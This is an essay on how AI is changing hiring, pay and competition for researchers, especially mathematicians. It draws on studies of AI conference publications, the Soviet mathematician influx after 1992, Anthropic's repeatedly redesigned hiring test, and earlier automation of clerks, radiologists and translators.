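In computer science, the most prestigious publications are often conference papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each paper a PhD student published at an AI conference before graduating was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of starting at one of the six large companies, an increase of about 9% relative to the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were instead associated with a higher chance of an academic job. The companies and universities were therefore not simply ranking the same people on the same scale.

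Publications also affect people who already have jobs. Wu's *Reveal or Conceal?* followed more than 40,000 computer scientists with PhDs and found that those who published at a conference were twice as likely as similar coworkers to move to a top technology company the next year.

People who publish may be better researchers, or keener to work for a large company. To isolate the effect of publication itself, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. They compared about 18,000 first-time authors, giving more weight to rejected authors whose review scores, publications and job histories resembled those of accepted ones. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following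 two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

Among students, an accepted paper helped men move to the large companies and women move to the tenure track, but not the reverse. Miserocchi and colleagues don't establish whether employers or the students' own preferences explain this difference.

Some of the pay gap between the best-paid researchers and good ones is due to chance, because peer review is noisy. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which a second review under a different editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. If two researchers write equally good papers, the one with the luckier review has a better chance at a job that pays several times as much. High pay is therefore not proof of exceptional ability, although luck should matter less over a long career with many papers.

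#### Scarce talent or scarce proof of it

Tervio (2009) argues that high pay in some professions comes from the difficulty of discovering talent rather than a shortage of it. An employer can't tell how good a newcomer is without trying them on a real project, which is expensive. If the newcomer turns out to be excellent, rivals find out and bid for them, so the employer that paid for the trial may not benefit. Employers therefore try too few newcomers and pay too much for people who have already proved themselves. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) also asks how much of the scarcity of talent is really a difficulty in discovering it.

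In Tervio's model, the profession ends up with too many mediocre incumbents, who keep their jobs because employers already know how able they are. They crowd out newcomers who might have been better. This is almost the reverse of the forecast for researchers.

Unknown researchers have the most trouble proving their ability when projects have high costs besides their pay. A company is unlikely to let one direct a $100 million computing budget just to find out whether they are good, so larger projects will probably favour people with a record. Cheap AI agents could help newcomers demonstrate their judgement on small projects before a company risks a large one on them.

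AI may also make publications less informative, as it already has with job applications. Jingyi Cui (2025) studied an AI tool that wrote cover letters. After it was introduced, the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the applicant got a reply weakened by 51%. Employers relied more on other signals, such as work history. Silbert simulated a market where employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In that market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

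Neither result is about researchers, whose employers can also interview them, ask their colleagues and read their work. But if the same thing happened to papers, the most able newcomers would find it harder to stand out, and no newcomer could easily match the advantage of people who built a reputation before AI could write papers.

Researchers who join companies also publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after the move, researchers who had joined one of the six large companies published about 57% fewer papers, relative to their earlier output, than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. As a result, only their employer can see some of what they can do. Similarly, Wu notes that when a company files a patent application for its researchers' work, rivals can't see the application for 18 months. A star with no recent public record may have trouble attracting the rival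 offer that pushes up the premium.

### AI's abilities or an investment boom

The rise in pay among AI researchers is good evidence for Rosen's theory, but weak evidence that AI which can do research makes the best researchers more valuable. Akcigit and colleagues date the sharp increase to the early 2010s, before AI could do research. In 2012, a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies concluded that neural networks trained on large amounts of data would be profitable. Those programs could label photographs, but they could not choose an experiment or prove a theorem.

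By 2021, when the earnings data end, companies were spending far more on data, chips and staff for each project, so a small improvement by one person was worth more. The design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017, worked better the more data and computing power it had. Around the same time, young researchers began leaving universities for large, established companies at a higher rate, while the rate for other companies stayed flat.

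The gap between top pay in industry and universities grew more than five times as much in AI as among scientists overall. This also favours investment as the explanation, because if software tools in general had been making the best scientists more valuable, the gap should have grown by similar amounts across the sciences.

The offers of June 2025 came later, when researchers were using AI to write code and run experiments, so both growing investment and AI's effect on researchers' productivity may have contributed. These causes are hard to separate at AI companies because better AI attracts more investment, which pays for further improvements. But if investors lost confidence, budgets would shrink and top pay would fall, even if AI kept making each researcher more productive. Top pay could also fall while investment was still growing if AI learned to choose research directions as well as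 the best researchers do.

Pure mathematics would be a cleaner test of whether AI's abilities alone raise the value of the best researchers, because AI has become extremely good at it and companies don't sell theorems. If AI alone had this effect, universities should be bidding up the pay of leading mathematicians who use it well, but the clearest bids come from AI companies. According to Jewish World Review, these companies attract leading academics with better pay, valuable data and immense computing power, and Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medalist who expected AI to surpass mathematicians very shortly, is among those now on leave from their universities.

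## What happens when papers multiply and posts do not

Most mathematicians will never get an offer from an AI company. They compete for university posts, and the number of posts changes slowly. If AI improves every candidate equally, the same people get the posts. The outcome changes only if posts disappear or the candidates' ranking changes.

### How a bar set by rank moves

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 posts, and a committee ranks them perfectly and hires the top 100. If the number of posts falls to 70, the cut-off moves from the 90th percentile to the 93rd. If ability follows a bell curve, the cut-off rises from 1.28 to 1.48 standard deviations above the average, where a standard deviation measures how much ability varies among applicants. The candidates ranked 71st to 100th miss out on a post, and nothing changes for anyone else. For example, a researcher at 1.4 standard deviations,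 who is better than about 92% of applicants, would have been hired for one of the 100 posts but not for one of the 70.

The cut-off would also be the 93rd percentile if about 1,430 people of similar quality applied for 100 posts.

Unequal access to AI also changes how candidates rank. Suppose there are still 100 posts for 1,000 people, but half of the candidates can use the best models, which make them look half a standard deviation better than they are. Candidates with access then need to be at about the 86th percentile of ability to get a post, and those without it at about the 94th. The group with access gets 71 of the posts. The bar for the other group is higher than it would be if everyone had equal access and there were 30 fewer posts.

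Etingof and Gerovitch expect that high costs and access restrictions will slow AI's effect on mathematics. But when researchers compete by rank, slow and uneven access harms those who get it last.

### The mathematicians who arrived after 1992

Mathematics has had a sudden influx of strong competition before. For most of the Soviet period, the state controlled whom its mathematicians could write to and where they could publish. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and the rest began competing for space in the same journals as everyone else. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), measured how this affected mathematicians already working in the United States.

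The study combined the American Mathematical Society's publication records with data on citations and doctoral degrees. The sample included 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the United States before 1990, and 336 Soviet émigrés who settled there. The émigrés averaged about 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with just under 7 for the Americans.

Decades of isolation had led the two countries to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with Americans who did not. They scored each American on how closely their earlier papers matched the Soviet spread across 63 fields, and looked at whose output changed after 1992.

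An American whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. The typical loss was much smaller, because almost nobody matched perfectly. The average PhD adviser scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Borjas and Doran also used careers up to 1991 to predict how much each group would have published if nothing had changed.

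| Group | Predicted papers a year, 1992–1999 | Actual papers a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans closest to Soviet work | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Quarter furthest from Soviet work | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 | −2% |

More than 300 exceptionally productive émigrés had joined American mathematics, but its total output had hardly grown. Their papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans did not write. The remaining difference of 2% could easily be due to chance. A second method, which covered 1992 to 2008, put the total about 4% above the prediction, which could also be due to chance.

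Borjas and Doran attribute this to the number of research jobs, which hardly changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. In the 82 highest-ranked departments, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians join the American profession, and all of them refused.

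#### Who lost

Early-career mathematicians suffered most. At any given time, a mathematician whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly was about 50% more likely to stop publishing for good than one whose work was unrelated to it. Among those who had published their first paper less than ten years earlier, the risk was about three times as high. By the same measure, there was no clear effect on more experienced mathematicians.

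Many of those who kept publishing had to move. Younger mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if theirs later hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to. Borjas and Doran estimate that people who left such institutions went to places that had published 91% fewer papers. They acknowledge that this figure looks implausible. It is large partly because the émigrés went to leading departments, and almost any move from one of those is to a department that publishes far less. The top departments published more than 8,000 papers each over 25 years, while those ranked around 200th published about 350.

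Strong mathematicians also lost out, which doesn't fit a forecast that only mid-level researchers will suffer. The quarter of American mathematicians whose work was closest to Soviet research published about 20% fewer papers in the most-cited 10% for their year. The estimated fall in papers in the most-cited 1% was smaller and could be due to chance.

Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, though they did not produce more major papers than before. They may have been doing better than their colleagues anyway. Opportunities to collaborate were also uneven, and were best in the departments where émigrés brought new competition. Only 2.8% of Americans ever wrote with an émigré, compared with 8.0% of those at the top 25 institutions whose work was closest to the Soviets'.

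### How AI differs from the émigrés

Mathematicians who emigrated from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union quickly brought a lot of good research into a profession with a nearly fixed number of jobs, as AI would. But they also needed jobs themselves, and in 1991–92 they made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty in the United States. AI does not need a post or a salary, so posts disappear only if universities decide they need fewer people.

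AI can still compete for space in journals and for readers' attention. To find out whether this competition alone does harm, Borjas and Doran compared countries. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, losses tended to be larger where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published more in international journals. India received only eight émigrés, yet the estimated effect there was almost as large as in the United States. Japan received seven and showed no loss. Ten countries are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that AI could damage careers even if universities kept every post.

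AI also covers every field, so researchers can't avoid it by working in a different one. In 1992, an American statistician was fairly safe from Soviet competition, and the quarter of mathematicians whose work was furthest from Soviet research published much more than predicted. However, Borjas and Doran measured how much some mathematicians lost relative to others, and competition that affects everyone equally doesn't change their ranking. Their results are therefore a better guide to what happens if AI improves unevenly, for example if it proves theorems in algebra much better than it designs statistical studies.

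Researchers who compete with AI can also use it. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told *The New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, was able to help. Few American mathematicians had a colleague like that, but anyone with a subscription can ask AI. If such collaboration protected the Americans who did it, AI should protect many more people because it is so widely available, though it can't protect all of them if the number of posts falls.

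Finally, the number of papers no longer depends on the number of posts. The émigrés published about 371 papers a year in the United States in the 1990s, and OpenAI's October release alone contained 722. The number of readers has not grown to match. Borjas and Doran point out that leading researchers can absorb only so much new work, so when more very good papers appear, reasonably good ones go unread. A mid-ranked mathematician could keep their job and publish as much as before, but fewer people might notice the results.

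### What a paper still shows about its author

By autumn 2026, automated submissions had overwhelmed journals, and several had stopped evaluating new manuscripts, according to *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026). In a November talk, *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) described the same surge in submissions and said that students and early-career researchers in particular did not know what to do. *Hostages* (2026) argues that mathematicians should go back to judging work by its quality rather than its quantity. It adds that nobody can realistically referee AI-written papers without using AI, so quality has become harder to judge.

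Economics went through a slower version of this before AI. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) cites research showing that submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the journals published fewer articles. Acceptance rates fell from about 15% to 6%, and the average paper became almost three times as long, partly because referees demanded more checks. Wang expects AI to speed this up. If everyone can add a hundred extra checks with little effort, journals will come to expect them, and adding them won't improve anyone's chances of publication.

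The larger problem for hiring committees is that a good paper may be weak evidence of its author's ability. Brandenberger and colleagues quote an early-career mathematician who asked how committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

To see who gains and loses when evidence gets worse, suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and the committee hires those with the highest scores. Each score depends partly on ability and partly on luck. The correlation between score and ability is 0.8 with good evidence and 0.4 with poor evidence, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be pure chance. The table shows each candidate's chance of being hired.

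| Candidate's true ability | 100 posts, good evidence | 70 posts, good evidence | 100 posts, poor evidence | 70 posts, poor evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional (98th percentile) | 70% | 58% | 30% | 23% |
| Good (84th percentile) | 21% | 13% | 17% | 12% |
| Average (50th percentile) | 2% | 1% | 8% | 5% |

Having fewer posts reduces the good candidate's chances by more than a third and the exceptional candidate's by about a sixth, which matches the forecast. But worse evidence cuts the exceptional candidate's chances by more than half, lowers the good candidate's only a little, and raises the average candidate's. It lowers the bar for true ability, even though candidates still need to be in the top tenth on paper.

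Nobody has measured how much AI has weakened the link between mathematicians' papers and their ability, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is only an illustration. Employers also have a strong incentive to look for better evidence of ability.

### A hiring test that AI kept passing

Anthropic had to do so early, because its own models kept passing its tests. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes a take-home test for engineers who make AI programs run faster. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip, and they could use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and it helped the company hire dozens of engineers. It was especially useful for candidates with little experience on their résumés, and several of the team's best engineers joined straight after their undergraduate degrees.

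By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then did better than almost everyone could within the four-hour limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the task from that point, and cut the limit to two hours.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that the chip's memory allowed no further improvement. Most people had made the same mistake. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best result by a human, who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

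Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and that people who were still useful at work should be able to show it with the tools they used there. Others suggested hiring only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, so anyone trying to direct Claude would always be behind, and the best strategy might have been to let Claude work on its own.

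Hume next tried a problem based on some of his trickiest work at Anthropic, and Claude solved that too, probably because engineers had written so much about similar problems. He finally succeeded with a set of puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, that use a tiny, strange set of instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the one it tried. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer resembled the job, and Hume writes that realistic tests may no longer be possible.

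Claude Opus 4.5 is much weaker than the models of autumn 2026, so the puzzles may not have lasted either. The best person with unlimited time still beat every Claude model Hume tried on the original problem. But few employers can ask applicants to work for weeks without pay.

Tests like this stop identifying good candidates before they stop identifying exceptional ones. Suppose AI does as well as the person ranked 50th out of 1,000. Everyone below that rank can submit AI's answer and get the same score. An employer with 100 jobs can identify the best 50 people but has to choose the other 50 from 950 candidates who look identical. If it chooses at random, someone ranked 60th, who would have been certain of a job before, now has about a 5% chance. Hume saw the first stage with Claude Opus 4, when the test could still pick out the strongest applicants, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it no longer could.

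Whether AI does more harm to good candidates or to exceptional ones therefore depends on whether the best people can still outperform it at what the employer measures. They mostly can't at proving theorems, so a published theorem now does little to distinguish even the best mathematicians unless a committee knows how they came to prove it.

### Judging people in person

Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to stop relying on papers as the main evidence about candidates. They think mathematics has an "ownership culture", in which people compete to be first to a theorem and turn the credit into jobs and prizes, and they think this culture can't survive if AI does most of the work. They want committees to look instead for what they call intellectual agency, which includes broad knowledge, independent vision, sound judgement and the ability to explain. Committees would assess it through talks,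 interviews, sustained conversation and letters from people who know the candidate well.

Under one proposal, committees would "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems", giving a theorem proved with heavy AI help the same credit as one proved without it. *Math after AI* (2026) describes a rival proposal from Weinreich, who wants AI-free papers to count for more in tenure decisions. It is unclear whether such papers could cite results that used AI. Committees would also have to trust authors to say what they had used, so the rule might reward dishonest candidates rather than skilled ones.

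Etingof and Gerovitch also want PhD programmes to change. A thesis would not have to contain a new proof, because originality can lie in questions, methods or connections. Oral examinations would supplement supervised written tests, and live mentoring would become more important. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests questions an examiner can ask in person, such as why a definition is natural, where the proof uses a particular assumption, what fails without it, and what the student would try next. A student who has only read an AI's proof will struggle with these.

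Etingof and Gerovitch propose mentoring students in small research groups led by a professor. The group discusses a problem, the students take notes, and the professor asks AI to respond to the notes. The students then check different parts of the response and write up the ideas that pass. A professor who runs such a group for a year sees how each student thinks, and can write a recommendation letter that covers more than the student's papers.

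*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) likewise expects departments to hire people who communicate mathematics well and help others understand it, including mathematics that AI has created. Explaining mathematics also takes serious expertise, since the paper estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years of hard work. But hiring for explanation could move some mid-ranked researchers ahead of people who are better at proving theorems. The paper acknowledges that future hiring will show whether its prediction is right.

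Theoretical computer scientists are reconsidering their own system too. The introduction to Braverman's December essay includes a request for researchers to complete a survey on how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that AI is superhuman at proving theorems.

### Exceptional or well connected?

A long conversation can reveal an exceptional person who has published little, but a committee does not have time to hold one with every applicant. If three professors spent two hours with each of 1,000 applicants, they would use 6,000 working hours, compared with 180 for 30 applicants. The committee therefore has to draw up a shortlist first, and if papers have become poor evidence, it will probably rely more on letters and on names its members recognise. The change favours exceptional people who reach the shortlist, but getting onto it may depend more on connections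 than before.

Oral examinations within a PhD programme are fairer in this respect, because every student takes them. They are less useful to outside employers, who can't easily compare a pass at one university with a pass at another. Hume's test gave unknown candidates a chance and put everyone on the same scale, but it had to change each time AI improved.

Wang's model explains why employers may turn to letters. It describes young economists who work as research assistants for a year or two, usually for low pay, in the hope of a strong letter and a place on a good PhD programme. Good work identifies the able assistants only if it would take the others more effort than the reward is worth. Suppose excellent work takes an able assistant 2 units of effort and a less able one 6, and the better chance of a PhD place is worth 4 units of effort. Only the able assistant does excellent work. If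 AI cuts the effort to 1.5 and 3, both do it, and the supervisor can't tell them apart.

In one version of this, which Wang calls "effort laundering", an assistant uses AI to produce polished work without much thought. Supervisors can respond by watching how assistants work and giving them problems that AI handles badly. A letter based on close observation is then worth more than the finished work.

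But the number of places also limits how much a strong letter helps. If 200 applicants have strong letters and there are 100 places, each has a 50% chance. If AI helps twice as many people earn strong letters, the chance falls to 25%. Supervisors also have reasons to mislead, and in the model only concern for their reputation stops them. They may overpraise a weak assistant to improve their placement record, or write a lukewarm letter to keep a good assistant for another year.

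Access to the right supervisor also matters. Wang predicts that professors who want a few outstanding papers will hire one assistant at most and involve them in developing ideas, while those who want many papers will hire people to manage AI. The first job would better prepare someone for a research career, and Wang worries that it will exist mainly at elite universities. The paper offers no data to test any of this, and a stray reference to "the user's query" suggests a chatbot drafted part of it, but the argument about fixed places is sound.

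In mathematics, supervisors seem to make a difference. Borjas and Doran found that students of Soviet émigrés went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even those at the same university. Students of Americans whose work was close to the Soviets' did worse after 1992. Better students may have chosen the émigrés, so teaching may not explain the whole difference. If hiring comes to depend on letters from people who have watched a candidate think, students without a well-placed supervisor will find both training and letters harder to get.

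## What earlier automation did to skilled occupations

The American mathematicians of the 1990s lost ground to other people, but clerks, translators and radiologists have had to compete with software. Some of these occupations shrank and became better paid, while others grew and became worse paid, depending largely on which parts of the job the software could do.

### Why the middle of the workforce shrank

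Before modern AI, a computer could usually do a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. Economists call such tasks routine. Examples include bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work. But people know how to do some things, such as making a convincing argument, without being able to write down the rules. Autor (2024) calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we know more than we can tell".

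As computers became cheap, employers needed fewer people for mostly routine jobs, many of which paid middling wages. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) reports that in the United States between 1980 and 2018, production jobs' share of total employment fell by about 2.1 percentage points per decade and clerical jobs' share by about 1 point. The share rose by 1.7 points for professionals, 1.1 for managers and 0.6 for low-paid personal services. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* adds that people who lost middle-wage jobs competed for low-paid ones, which lowered pay in those jobs even where computers couldn't do the work.

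This kind of polarisation concerns the whole workforce, and the middle that shrank was largely clerks and machine operators. A professor at an ordinary university and a star at a leading AI company both belong to the professional group, which grew. The finding therefore doesn't predict that a profession of PhDs will split into a few stars and everyone else. It also reflects a limit of earlier automation, which required someone to write down the rules for a task. AI has largely overcome that limit because language models learn from examples.

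In studies of earlier automation, employment fell in occupations with many routine tasks, but pay often didn't fall, and in some it rose.

### Expert tasks and inexpert tasks

To explain the puzzle, Autor and Thompson ask whether computers took over an occupation's harder or easier tasks. They compare two kinds of clerk who did a lot of routine work in 1980.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
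|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Filing, arithmetic, basic bookkeeping | Tracking stock, calculating prices |
| What people still did | Resolving discrepancies, solving problems | Counting and stocking goods |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Expertise pays well only when it is scarce. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) contrasts crossing guards, who earn about $36,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $137,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, while very few could work as an air traffic controller.

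The theory assumes that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the reverse, and that whoever holds a job must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do. When software takes over an expert task, people without that skill can enter the occupation, which pushes pay down. When it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, fewer people can do the job, and those who can earn more.

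To test this, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task required. They counted a word as expert if it was rare and appeared mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually appears in writing about economics, but "pernicious" doesn't because, though rare, it could appear in writing about almost any subject. They then matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, using software that compares the meanings of sentences. This showed which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computer systems.

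When these changes raised the expertise an occupation required by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% fewer jobs, since the difficulty of tasks affects how many people can do them. Pay and employment both rose with the number of tasks, which affects how much work there is to do. An occupation with 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs.

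These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also used the routine tasks that each occupation had in 1977 to predict how computers would change it. Where routine tasks had been the easier part of the job, the remaining work required more expertise and pay rose. Where they had been the harder part, expertise requirements and pay fell. The effect on employment was clear only after the researchers left out four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The theory assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these four lost nearly all of their tasks.

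A simpler possible explanation for the fall in accounting jobs is that each clerk could get through more work, while businesses had only so many accounts to reconcile. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible and call their evidence illustrative. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) contain similarly cautious predictions that pay will stay flat or fall when an occupation loses expert tasks, and that employment will stay flat or fall when it loses inexpert ones.

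Their measure also works less well for scientists. Descriptions of scientific work often combine ordinary words, such as "devises procedures for physical testing of materials", so the method underestimates how expert the work is.

### Which tasks AI is taking from researchers

A mathematician searches the literature, proves routine lemmas, writes code to test examples, looks for the main proof, chooses questions and explains results. If AI takes over only the searching, routine lemmas and code, the theory predicts that mathematicians will be affected as accounting clerks were. If it takes over the main proof and leaves people to explain and check it, they may be affected as inventory clerks were.

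Losing easy tasks can also widen the gap between researchers. Suppose two people each spend 30 hours a week on routine work and 10 hours choosing research directions. An hour of routine work is worth 1 for both, but an hour of choosing directions is worth 1 for one person and 2 for the other, so they contribute 40 and 50 a week. If AI takes over the routine work and both spend all 40 hours choosing directions, they contribute 40 and 80. The stronger researcher's lead grows from 25% to 100% without any change in ability. If AI instead took over choosing directions and left them the routine work, they would contribute the same amount.

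This doesn't necessarily mean the absolute bar rises. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, the hardest remaining task determines who can do a job, so removing easy tasks doesn't change the entry requirement. In their empirical analysis, they instead use the average difficulty of an occupation's tasks. Under the formal model, a researcher who is just good enough at the hardest part of the job would still qualify after AI took over proving lemmas. But they would spend more of the week on the part they do worst, and an employer with a choice of candidates would care more about how well they do it.

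In pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI now does the easy tasks and much of the hardest one, proving theorems. The bar for researchers will fall only if the tasks left to people are easier than those AI has taken over. Explaining a known proof to undergraduates may be easier than proving a theorem, but deciding whether a new theory deserves ten years of work probably isn't.

Industrial computer science is closer to the case of the accounting clerks, because AI there mostly automates coding and other well-defined tasks. These tasks only support a senior researcher's main work, but they are a large part of what a new PhD can offer.

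Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, make the same distinction between junior and senior software engineers. AI takes over standard code and routine debugging, which leaves senior engineers more time for design and should raise their pay. But writing working code was the junior engineers' most expert task. They predict lower entry-level pay and perhaps more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. Averages for the whole occupation could hide both effects.

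Autor and Thompson's model predicts more jobs when an occupation becomes easier to enter, because customers buy much more of its output when it becomes cheaper. That prediction doesn't fit universities, where the number of posts is fixed. Easier entry there lowers the skill needed to do the work, but a candidate must outrank more competitors to get a post.

### Radiologists

People who doubt that AI will replace experts often cite radiologists. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most.

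Ten years later, the United States had about 10% more radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives a lower average of $520,000 but calculates that pay had risen 48% since 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

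Hinton was partly right about the technology. CheXNet, a free program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and US regulators later cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most of these looked for a single condition in one type of image. Their accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they had not been trained on. A 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI.

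A program's test score can also be a poor guide to its usefulness at work. In the 1990s, trials suggested that an earlier kind of software helped radiologists find breast cancer. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI did all the reading and the other work took as long per case as before, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists as before if the number of cases grew by the same percentage.

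When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Doctors ordered more scans because they got results sooner. Between 2000 and 2008, scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. Demand also grew for other reasons, including an aging population. According to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*, the US population aged 65 and over grew by 38.6% between 2010 and 2020.

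The law also protects radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Some insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes on its own. In effect, these rules limit AI to advising, however accurate it becomes.

Radiologists also benefit from a shortage of trained people. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage partly to a lack of federal funding for training posts. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Imaging technicians are also scarce, and the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 short, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*. Average pay can't show whether the gap between the best radiologists and ordinary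 ones widened. But with so many vacancies, a qualified radiologist probably didn't need to be exceptional to find work.

*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand because their supply is limited, so a fall in demand might reduce pay without reducing employment. Pay also rose, so the objection doesn't support Hinton's forecast, but it weakens the comparison with mathematics, where there are too few posts rather than too few people.

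### Translators

Translators had much less legal protection. A reader who wants the gist of a foreign article can use a free program, and no insurer requires a translator's signature. Google Translate was released as an app in 2010, and machine translation improved greatly around 2016, when developers began using neural networks.

Michigan Public (2024) cites official figures showing that the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalisation. This growth does not rule out harm from translation software.

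Llanos-Paredes and Frey found otherwise by comparing 695 local labour markets. Translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The researchers supported this with an instrumental variable, a method that tries to isolate differences in use that weren't caused by the market for translators. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the effect at about 28,000 fewer posts. Employment can therefore grow quickly while software replaces people, as long as something else increases demand faster.

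According to a Convoco essay about the same research, the industry's US revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is about 1% a year, which is too slow to support many more jobs if each translator can produce much more text.

Translators' work also divided into two kinds. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that clients still paid extra for human translation in law and medicine, where mistakes can have serious consequences. In other fields, many clients bought machine translations corrected by a person, which cost about 40% less. Translators earned less per word but completed more words an hour. A translator whose rate per word fell by the same 40% would have to complete 67% more words an hour to earn as much as before.

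This resembles Wick's forecast for mathematics, with specialists on top and a larger group doing cheaper work. But the specialists' advantage may not have lasted. AI Directory, which summarises an analysis by the *Financial Times*, describes a translator of legal and academic texts whose rate per word had fallen by about half. It also reports that translators' share of US employment had fallen almost 20% from its peak over five years, and that their typical pay had dropped below the average for the whole economy. One translator's rates are weak evidence, but the broader figures suggest that demand eventually stopped growing fast enough to offset the effect of the software.

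Autor and Thompson's theory explains the lower pay, since machines took over the expert task of producing the translation. It also predicts that less expert people will enter the occupation and employment will rise, yet translators' share of jobs fell. One likely reason is that a person still needs to know both languages well to correct a machine's mistakes, so even if translators now only check machine output, the job may not be much easier to learn.

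Mathematics could have the same problem. Judging whether an AI's theorem is interesting, or whether its definitions are the right ones, requires much of the same training as proving theorems. Mathematicians could then earn less for their old expertise without the profession becoming easier to enter.

### When machines do nearly everything

Some skilled workers lost their occupation altogether. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe how factories quickly replaced the small workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters after 1815. These artisans had spent years learning their trades, while the new factory work was simpler and gruelling. Working-class living standards didn't begin to rise for about five decades.

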